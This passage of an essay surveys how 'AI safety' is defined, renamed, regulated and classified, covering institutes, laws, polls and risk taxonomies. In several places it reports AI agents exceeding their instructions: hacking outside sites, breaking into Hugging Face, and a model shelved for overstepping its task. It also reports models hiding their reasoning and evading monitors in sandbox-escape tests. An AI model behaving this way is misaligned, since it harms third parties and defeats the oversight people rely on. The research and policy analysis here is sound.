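The work on human influence connects the two. In one study, people and chatbots play a game in which a detective tries to tell from a conversation whether another player is lying about their gender. The institute studies deception partly because it could help scammers or harm users, but the institute also describes this kind of behaviour as a critical link in the chain of events that could lead to a loss of control. A conversation that a moderator would find harmless can therefore be useful evidence about takeover.

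Both kinds of work have continued. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a five-language test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. In December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warning that "Alignment is not solved" and that overseers therefore need to be able to track what agents do.

A common way to do this is to have one model read another's actions and written reasoning, and block anything dangerous. The institute found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they also evaded a monitor more often if it could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the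 warning, that some properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they expected.

Kyle had left room for this research by warning, in both his statement and his letter, that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The renaming therefore kept takeover, crime and manipulation together and removed bias, the part of the old remit closest to AI ethics. It didn't separate takeover prevention from output moderation. The government also still used the word "safety" in places. In August 2026, after the institute's own tests had gone wrong, The Indian Express quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on the need for a British organisation "to test the safety of AI". His full title is Minister for AI and Online Safety, so he is also responsible for the content of social networks.

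In June 2025, a few months after Britain renamed its institute, the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The word "safety" had become politically awkward in Washington, partly because people associated it with moderating speech, but the centre's remit still includes the dangers that safety researchers consider most serious. The centre also tests models from some of the same companies as its British counterpart. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the two institutes don't follow a common standard, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

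### The *International AI Safety Report* narrows its scope

Governments also commission summaries of the evidence, and the most prominent one has changed in a similar way. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped all four subjects and covered only "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

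They give two reasons. Uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so a careful review of the evidence is especially valuable there, and other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel, can assess the broader concerns. They also cite the 2023 summit declaration, which emphasised particular risks at the frontier while recognising wider effects on fairness, accountability and privacy.

The frontier argument explains some of the omissions better than others. Biased lending software can be primitive, so there is a case for leaving it out of a review of the most advanced systems. But the environmental impact of training a very large model and the copyright in the books its developer used are both frontier issues. A more convincing reason for omitting them is that other bodies are responsible for them, provided those bodies do the work.

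The narrower edition still covers much more than takeover, including a good deal of output moderation. Its chapters, grouped under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, deal with fraud, sexual images made without consent, cyberattacks, unreliable answers, lost jobs and threats to human autonomy, as well as loss of control. In a foreword that takes a broader view than the report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion.

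The report's new scope and Britain's renaming of its institute aren't entirely independent evidence of how governments see the field. The AI Security Institute provides part of the report's secretariat, and the institute and the report both grew out of the 2023 summit, although Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the report's content.

### Separate laws for catastrophes and companions

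Two laws that California passed in the autumn of 2025 appear to follow the two-way split. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from the most powerful models, and SB 243 covers companion chatbots. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

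| | SB 53 | SB 243 | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, especially those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Operators of companion chatbots | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| Main harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Suicide and self-harm, sexual content for minors, mistaking a chatbot for a person | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
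| Typical duty | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and publish it | Assess and reduce the risks, and document this for the EU's AI Office |

SB 243 is largely about output moderation. An operator must try to prevent its chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People who suffer an injury because an operator broke these rules can sue.

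SB 53 covers more than takeover. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. It also includes a model that gives expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, which a developer would mainly try to prevent with refusals and filters. Either danger counts only if it could cause enough death or damage in a single incident.

SB 53 and SB 243 divide harms by size and by product. If a chatbot encouraged one teenager to kill himself, SB 243 would apply, but the harm would be far below the threshold in SB 53. A general assistant that some people treat as a friend could come under both laws, and its developer might use the same training to comply with both.

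Much misbehaviour by AI agents falls outside these laws. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the break-in met those conditions is debatable. SB 243 clearly does not apply, since nobody was using the agents for companionship.

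The EU code groups loss of control with weapons and cyberattacks, much as SB 53 does, but it adds harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the code could cover bias if it were serious enough. A different part of the AI Act covers more ordinary discrimination and classes software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk. European law thus covers takeover, manipulation and biased lending in a single statute, but it gives different duties to different companies, and its divisions don't match the two-way split.

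### Consumer protection for rogue agents

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is applying a much older kind of law to both chatbots and agents. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither test is specific to AI or depends on whether the harm came from a chatbot's words or an agent's actions.

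The commission looked at chatbots first, demanding information in September 2025 from OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI, Snap and Character.ai about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies design chatbots' personalities, make money from users' attention and protect young people, according to Jacobs in *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm*. The inquiry followed lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, and one of its concerns was unhealthy emotional dependence.

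A year later the same agency was investigating AI agents. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies after they disclosed that their systems had gone beyond users' instructions and tried to hack outside websites (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

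Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. If a company told customers that its agents stayed within their instructions while its own tests showed otherwise, the commission could call the marketing deceptive. It would not have to prove that anyone was close to losing control of AI.

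Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before the FTC's subpoenas became public, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Their case is about young people's safety and mental health on ChatGPT, so in the same week public authorities used the same type of law to address both agents that hack and a chatbot's effects on teenagers.

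Consumer law is harder to apply to the agents, though. Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's test but wasn't a customer who had relied on a promise about it, and most of the agents ran an unreleased model. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking somebody. That principle is broader than protecting customers from false advertising, and the commission hasn't said whether it has found any violation. If the commission relies mainly on rules against deception, a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less about its agents, without making them any easier to control.

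## Does it help or harm to use one name for everything?

A law can regulate companion chatbots or biological risks without using the phrase "AI safety". But people who raise money, run campaigns or advise politicians need a name for their subject, and they disagree about whether one name should cover all of it.

The dispute intensified in early 2024, after Google's Gemini generated pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. In March a committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what "AI safety" should include, and Semafor published arguments from both sides.

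### Separate names for separate problems

Yudkowsky told Semafor that preventing extinction and making banks' AI systems lend fairly need different names, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Experiments give his view some support, since a model that has learned to cheat can still pass a test for malicious answers. But the two problems could have separate names and still share a broader one.

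Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to be even more precise, so that someone worried about deepfakes would say "deepfakes". He guessed that "safety" had become about as broad as it ever would and that people would soon start using other words. He was fairly accurate about governments, since Britain and the United States both dropped the word from their AI institutes' names the next year. But precise names work best for harms that people already know about. Few people would have thought to name the danger of several hundred agents breaking into a company to find out how a test was scored, and a research programme limited to named harms could easily have missed it.

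The wrong name can also lead people to the wrong remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an October 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to treating biological attacks as an "AI safety" problem for alignment to solve, because they think AI amplifies dangers that societies were already neglecting. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries, but governments didn't pay for it. Calling the problem "pandemic preparedness" would direct attention to such measures, which would also help against natural diseases. Developers would still have to decide what their models will tell strangers about viruses.

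A broad name may hide disagreements about what a chatbot should refuse to do. Most people would probably agree that it shouldn't explain how to make poison from household products. Far fewer would want it to refuse to joke about religious figures. If a company calls both refusals "safety", people who support the first may end up endorsing the second. A government could require chatbots to follow Xi Jinping Thought and call that safety too. These examples are a good reason to specify what a rule forbids, but they give little support to splitting AI safety into takeover and output moderation, because the poison and the jokes would both fall under output moderation.

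Andrew Critch, who works on existential risk, thinks people have an incentive to be vague. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, he describes "conflationary alliances", large coalitions that form around blurred ideas like "alignment" and "security". In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum posts, he says he wants "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" to replace "long-term" risk and safety as names for his own subject. The *x* stands for "existential", which indicates how much is at stake without implying that the danger is far away.

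New names may not prevent confusion, however. AI ethics and AI safety already have separate names, but Krueger jokes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that ethics researchers mistake safety researchers for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, while accelerationists mistake safety researchers for ethicists.

### Ng's alternative: "responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, would replace "AI safety" with "responsible AI". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, a letter from February 2025, he argues that a general-purpose technology is neither safe nor unsafe. He finds the idea of "laptop safety" silly because the harm depends on how somebody uses the laptop. He wants to stamp out deepfake pornography, misinformation and addictive products, but he regards them as harmful applications of AI. He contrasts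 this with an unsafe aeroplane, which is likely to have an accident even when a skilled pilot is paying attention.

Some AI systems resemble the aeroplane by Ng's test. Since Ng wrote, OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it tended to go beyond its authorised task. That is a fault in the model and could affect even a careful user. Ng's term fits misuse well, but people who work on faults like Astra's would still need another word.

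Ng also wants to change what people work on. He thinks Britain's 2023 summit slowed European AI without making anyone safer, by wasting time on "science-fiction" fears, so someone who shares those fears would have reason to resist the new name. Ng says that language shapes thought, but he gives no evidence that this change would have the effect he hopes for. Organisations can also move people from one label to the other quite easily. Semafor reports that Google told *Wired* it had moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into Trust and Safety.

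### Who changed the meaning?

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, denies that the definition has recently expanded. She told Semafor that academic researchers, and then companies' trust and safety teams, worked out what algorithmic systems needed to be safe, and that they always defined safety broadly. In her account, Britain tried in 2023 to narrow the term to technical problems with future advanced AI. American policy kept the broad meaning, which included young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

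*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) supports part of this account. Ahmed complains that the idea of safety behind the British summit ignored people who had lost state benefits through an AI system's error or been refused asylum because of a mistranslation. But Ahmed also says the field of AI safety began as a hobby in a few small communities, many of whose members worried about existential risk. This fits the early publications better than Nelson's version does. Nelson is right that platforms had long used "safety" broadly, but they weren't using the phrase "AI safety". Her description of Britain's institute is also too simple, since its founding document included tests for biased outputs.

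Yudkowsky gave Semafor a different explanation, guessing that people who work on bias were broadening every term for anti-extinction work in an effort to kill it. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, also thought the confusion was deliberate, and said it benefited people obsessed with diversity. Neither gave evidence of a plan. Krueger's history counts against the idea, because researchers who feared extinction began to broaden "AI safety" themselves in about 2015. They left fairness out, so other people must have added it later, but those people may simply have thought unfair systems were unsafe.

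Being first to use a phrase doesn't give anyone a right to it. A better argument, from Nelson, is that companies and governments can use advanced technology to gain power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, so making AI safe has to include protecting those things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar philosophical case for a definition based on harm.

### Does moderation make the whole subject partisan?

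Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, argued that combining the issues of chatbot diversity and bioweapons would expose both to "toxic political discourse" and make success less likely. Somebody at the White House panel feared that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". They predicted that moderation would become a partisan issue, people who dislike it would start to distrust anything called AI safety, and work against catastrophes would then lose support.

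According to Axios, many people on the right took Gemini's images of the founding fathers as proof that big technology companies had built "woke" machines. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Donald Trump signed an executive order on the subject in July 2025, saying that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its examples are all about output, such as a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another that wouldn't make images celebrating white people's achievements. The order never mentions takeover or "AI safety", and it uses "existential threat" only for the danger it says diversity programmes pose to reliable AI. So the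 administration could attack one kind of moderation without attacking takeover prevention.

There is some evidence for the second step among politicians. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. But the American institute kept working on the most serious dangers when "safety" was dropped from its name, so the change seems to have affected the name more than the work.

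If the distrust had spread to voters, Republicans should now be much less worried about AI than Democrats. The table compares the parties in four polls: a Pew survey summarised in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a Politico poll reported in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), an Associated Press poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) of likely voters in Georgia.

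| Poll | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 61% | 72% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Development should pause | 44% | 58% |
| Associated Press, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About half | About three-quarters |
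| Georgia, October 2026 | Government should do more to regulate AI | 61% | 82% |

(Politico's poll sorted people by their vote in 2024, and the figures for "at least a moderate risk" add up three of its answers.)

Worry about AI is common in both parties. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, also said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The strongest form of Albergotti's prediction, that the right would stop taking the danger seriously, therefore hasn't come true among voters.

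Resentment of moderation may have made Republicans less concerned about AI. Pew found them more concerned than Democrats before 2025, while Democrats were more worried in the 2026 polls. The polls used different questions, so they don't establish a trend, and resentment is only one possible cause. Republicans may also be following a president who supports the industry. During the 2024 campaign, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would handle AI regulation better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. Yet this was the smallest partisan gap on any issue in the survey.

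These polls also measured opinions about AI, which may differ from reactions to the name. A better test would describe the same policy as "AI safety" to some people and "AI security" to others, with and without a rule about offensive speech, and compare support by party.

### The "hoax"

The events of September 2026 suggest that warnings of a takeover can become partisan even when moderation is not involved. Early that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Trump responded by calling the danger a hoax. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how personal Trump's campaign against these warnings became.

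Trump compared the warnings to climate change and blamed the "Radical Left" for both, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026). In posts quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". None of these remarks mentions offensive chatbots or diversity, so a more exact name such as "existential safety" would have done little to protect anyone from them.

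There are other explanations for the backlash. The Los Angeles Times column points to money, because AI investment supports the American economy and the planned share sales of OpenAI and Anthropic could affect many people's pensions. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups helped spread the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. Johnston is a critic of the industry, and he admits that well-funded groups were also promoting warnings about AI.

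The right is also divided. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) contrasts a "tech right", which wants American companies to advance without regulation, with a populist right that distrusts those companies. Steve Bannon, a Trump loyalist, agreed with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders that continuing without a plan was too dangerous. The older quarrel over moderation doesn't explain this division very well, though it may have made the warnings easier to describe as left-wing.

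### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics on the other side worry that discussing takeover draws attention away from everything else. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument is that the public, newspapers and politicians have limited attention, so concern about a speculative disaster will displace concern about discrimination and fraud. If this is right, a shared name makes the problem worse, because a government can say it is dealing with "AI safety" while doing nothing about discrimination or fraud.

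Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

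The headlines about extinction modestly raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not reliably change in the third, though they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

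One result did point the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Running many tests produces some effects by chance, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. The drop still counts as evidence of distraction, but the evidence is weak.

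People who put existential risk first welcomed the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts its result but objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom", and argues that one worry about AI usually encourages another. *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* reports a similar result from a survey of only 82 people. Those more concerned about safety also tended to be more concerned about bias (correlation 0.28), and people who answered questions about safety first were more supportive of policies against bias.

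Hoes and Gilardi also found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups, so people seem to distinguish them even when experts use one name for both. But the "immediate" group isn't the same as output moderation, since it included job losses.

These experiments tested readers, but much of the distraction argument is about institutions. A reader can rate every danger highly, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and says that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, so their results can't show what years of such news might do.

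The evidence on institutions is suggestive at best. Companies that cut their trust and safety teams may have been saving money, and Britain's institute took on more work against crime when it dropped its work on bias. A proper test would follow budgets, hearings and bills over several years to see whether money and time for one subject fell when attention to the other rose.

Newspapers are an intermediate case. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Coxon's resignation got far more coverage than the agents' attacks on real companies, and they blame a media environment that favours existential risk over better-grounded concerns. But the attacks got little attention when they came to light earlier in the summer, so the resignation couldn't have displaced them from the news. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that hacks are in the news every day and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people, which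 may explain the lack of coverage.

### A coalition or a second cause?

Another argument for one broad name is that people who fear different harms will have more influence together. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" being people outside the field) makes this argument. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, says that rich technologists talking about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. McCoy calls these issues symptoms and says the disease is a small group of investors and executives gaining enormous power without accountability. *We are fighting a shared battle* similarly traces the development of more dangerous systems to a very small number of companies.

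Few voters are campaigning about AI yet. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out what would make people act. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least persuasive in each set. This made people choose between worries, which a rating scale does not. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall.

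This supports the coalition, with some reservations. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and their results depend on how well they wrote each message. Messages about inequality and mental health also did badly, so adding more causes won't necessarily attract more people. They ran the test in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon's warning about superintelligence got more attention than any message about jobs.

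Some people who put extinction first think they would lose too much by joining a coalition. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that safety could become an "omnicause", a movement for every complaint about AI, and that whatever law passed would then leave out existential risk. A popular demand like a halt to data centres may also be poor policy. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht adds that which policies are useful keeps changing with the technology. For example, a rule based on the computing power used in training may become less useful if developers start using more computing power when the model answers questions. It is hard to keep thousands of people marching for a demand that changes every year. McCoy replies that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that groups that stay out of politics will have no influence over the result.

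*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* compares the field to an astronomer who has found an asteroid that may hit the Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform between television interviews. Viewers would reasonably wonder how serious the asteroid was. The essay blames part of the climate movement's trouble with Republicans on activists who took up every other progressive cause, and advises safety organisations to find supporters in both parties.

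But the essay's examples of distractions are housing, immigration and the Middle East, which have little to do with AI, so its advice doesn't clearly apply to someone who campaigns about both chatbots that harm children and agents that escape control. One commenter on the essay thought the field had already lost more by avoiding the left, whose distrust of commercial motives might have discouraged safety researchers from joining AI companies. The essay's author replied that much of the left considers AI a scam, and so rejects the belief that makes takeover an urgent concern.

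People can cooperate without agreeing on a name. California's separate laws on catastrophic risks and companion chatbots didn't depend on treating the two as one subject. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, proposes something similar for campaigners. Some would present AI risk to conservatives as a matter of crime and security, while others worked with trade unions on jobs, so each group could speak plainly to its own allies. This arrangement might be fragile, because a senator who joined over crime would have no particular reason to support a limit on superintelligence.

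## Which taxonomy is most useful for organising the work?

People who award research grants, test models or keep a register of accidents need stable categories, whereas campaigners can change their vocabulary for each audience. Dividing the work into takeover prevention and output moderation also leaves out harms like biased lending. There are many alternatives. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 74 lists and taxonomies of AI risks in its current version, dated March 2026. On average, each covers only 8 of the 24 kinds of risk that appear across the collection.

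A good taxonomy should do five things.

- *Cover everything.* Every case should have a place.
- *Give each case one place.* If a case belongs in two categories, two departments may both count it, or each may leave it to the other.
- *Produce agreement.* Different people who sort the same cases should get the same result. Otherwise, a rise in "misuse" might only mean that somebody new had started doing the sorting.
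- *Point to a remedy or an owner.* Sorting accidents by the day of the week would pass the first three tests perfectly, but it wouldn't help anyone prevent the next one.
- *Last.* New capabilities shouldn't force people to redraw the categories every year.

Covering everything conflicts with keeping categories distinct. Slattery and colleagues observe that many taxonomies try to include everything but let their categories overlap, while others have distinct categories but leave things out.

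Sorting harms also differs from sorting research. A hospital sorts its patients by illness but its laboratories by technique, because one technique, such as a blood test, helps with many illnesses. In AI safety, one monitoring method may help against both fraudsters and disobedient agents. A taxonomy that works well for recording harms could therefore be a poor guide to dividing a research budget.

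### Four schemes for harms

Bengio and colleagues use three categories of risk in the international report that governments commissioned. *Malicious use* covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* are either failures of reliability or loss of control. *Systemic risks* result from the widespread use of capable AI. The 2026 edition discusses two, disruption to jobs and threats to human autonomy.

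The categories overlap more than their names suggest. The section on loss of control, which falls under malfunctions, covers *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people in charge. In *passive* loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer really run things. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar scenarios partly under human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk. Their section on malfunctions also considers a person who deliberately directs an AI system to escape control, which sounds more like malicious use.

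Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides risks into four areas. In *misuse*, a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In *misalignment*, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. A *mistake* is harm that the system didn't know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm.

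Shah and colleagues divide harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the defences differ. Against a malicious user, a developer can train the model to refuse, watch for abuse, limit dangerous abilities to vetted customers and stop thieves from copying the model. Against a misaligned model, the developer first tries to train it better, using AI systems to help people check its work. In case that fails, the developer also restricts what the model can do and monitors what it does. Ordinary safety engineering deals with most mistakes. Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to supply.

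This scheme splits takeover itself across three categories. An AI system might gain control because somebody told it to (misuse) or because it had acquired the wrong goals (misalignment). People might also give up control gradually (structural risk). Shah and colleagues expect defences against a person who wants an AI takeover to resemble defences against terrorists who want help with a weapon more than defences against a misaligned model.

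Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, give another reason to keep the first two areas apart. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, presumably because a system that reliably does what people want can also do what malicious people want. They think alignment needn't have this effect in principle. But if one risk can rise as the other falls, a single "safety" score could improve while one of them got worse.

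Stamos sorts problems mainly by who or what causes the harm. In existential or alignment problems, the AI system itself causes it. In operational problems, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, the AI system causes harm unintentionally. In misuse, a person uses AI as a tool to cause harm, and in societal problems, the harm emerges from widespread adoption. Stamos also compared ten published frameworks with his four categories. He judged that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on severe risks cover existential problems and misuse but not operational or societal problems, while the EU's AI Act covers all four.

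Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks that other people had listed in the 74 documents, then adapted two existing taxonomies until the risks fit. They wanted a common reference because writers use the same word for different things. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens.

Their first taxonomy asks three questions about causes:

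- *Entity:* did a person or an AI system cause the harm?
- *Intent:* was the harm an expected result of pursuing some goal, or an unexpected one?
- *Timing:* did it happen before or after the system's deployment?

Each question also has a third answer, "other", for cases that are mixed or unclear. The documents attributed about as many risks to AI systems (42%) as to people (38%). Most of the risks (62%) arose after deployment, and 13% arose before it.

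The second taxonomy sorts risks by their effects. It groups the 24 narrower kinds of risk into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to belong to more than one domain.

### Sorting the eight cases

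The table applies these schemes to the same eight cases as before. The placements follow each scheme's published definitions, or its authors' placement of a similar case where they discuss one. Others could reasonably place some cases differently. The last column gives entity, intent and timing, in that order.

| Case | Two-way split | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Stamos | Slattery and colleagues: domain | Slattery and colleagues: cause |
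|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial slur | Output moderation | Malicious use or malfunction | Misuse or misalignment | Misuse or operational | Discrimination and toxicity | Other, other, after |
| Sexual deepfake | Output moderation | Malicious use | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious actors | Human, intentional, after |
| Companion chatbot and self-harm | Output moderation | Systemic | Misalignment or structural | Operational | Toxicity or human-computer interaction | Other, unintentional, after |
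| Help towards a biological weapon | Both | Malicious use | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious actors or AI system safety | Human, intentional, after |
| Hugging Face break-in | Takeover prevention | Malfunction | Misalignment | Existential or operational | AI system safety | AI, intentional, before |
| Training episode | Takeover prevention | Malfunction | Misalignment | Existential | AI system safety | AI, intentional, before |
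| Discriminatory lending | None | None | Misalignment | Operational or societal | Discrimination and toxicity | AI, unintentional, after |
| Decline of journalism | None | Systemic | Structural | Societal | Socioeconomic harm | Other, unintentional, after |
| Cases with one place, several, none | 5, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 | 6, 2, 0 | 5, 3, 0 | 6, 2, 0 | 8, 0, 0 |

A difference between five and six means nothing with so few cases, several of them chosen for their difficulty. The cases that a scheme cannot place at all are more informative. The two-way split has no place for two cases, and Bengio and colleagues have no place for discriminatory lending, because they dropped bias from their scope and cover only general-purpose AI. The other schemes have a place for every case.

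The last column has a perfect score because any case that doesn't fit elsewhere can be classified as "other". Three of the eight cases needed that category for the first question, as did 21% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded. Including a category for unclear cases keeps a database complete, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about them.

Some placements are disputed only because a fact is missing. Once we know whether a user provoked the slur, the schemes that sort by cause can put it in one category. The seven domains avoid this problem because they sort by effect, and a slur is toxic content whether or not a user provoked it.

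The lending case exposes a deeper problem in DeepMind's scheme, which counts harm as misalignment when the system causes it "knowingly" but uses that word very broadly. Shah and colleagues count a system as knowing something if the cause of the harm lies in the model or its training, even if the model couldn't put it into words. Their examples of misalignment include a program that rejects too many loan applications from a minority group because of what it learned in training. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral has made a mistake, in their terms, because nothing in the system contained that information.

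Biased lending therefore shares a category with a model that schemes against its overseers. Looking inside the lending program for the reasons behind its decisions might help if it was using race directly. But treating it like an untrustworthy employee would do nothing for the applicant, and a regulator would probably start by comparing rejection rates. The categories were meant to group problems with similar remedies, but this one covers biased lending only by grouping problems whose remedies differ. Shah and colleagues would not be very troubled by this, since they write that their areas are "not a categorization" and may overlap or leave things out. They are also mainly interested in harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly.

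Stamos's scheme doesn't settle the lending case either. In his comparison of frameworks, he puts the EU's rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover software that assesses creditworthiness, under operational problems, but he puts the fairness section of an American government framework under societal ones.

The schemes differed most in how they classified companion chatbots. Bengio and colleagues discuss them under human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk, although one person's death isn't obviously a result of widespread deployment. Shah and colleagues treat a model's tendency to agree with its user as misalignment, but list companions that distract people from real relationships as a structural risk.

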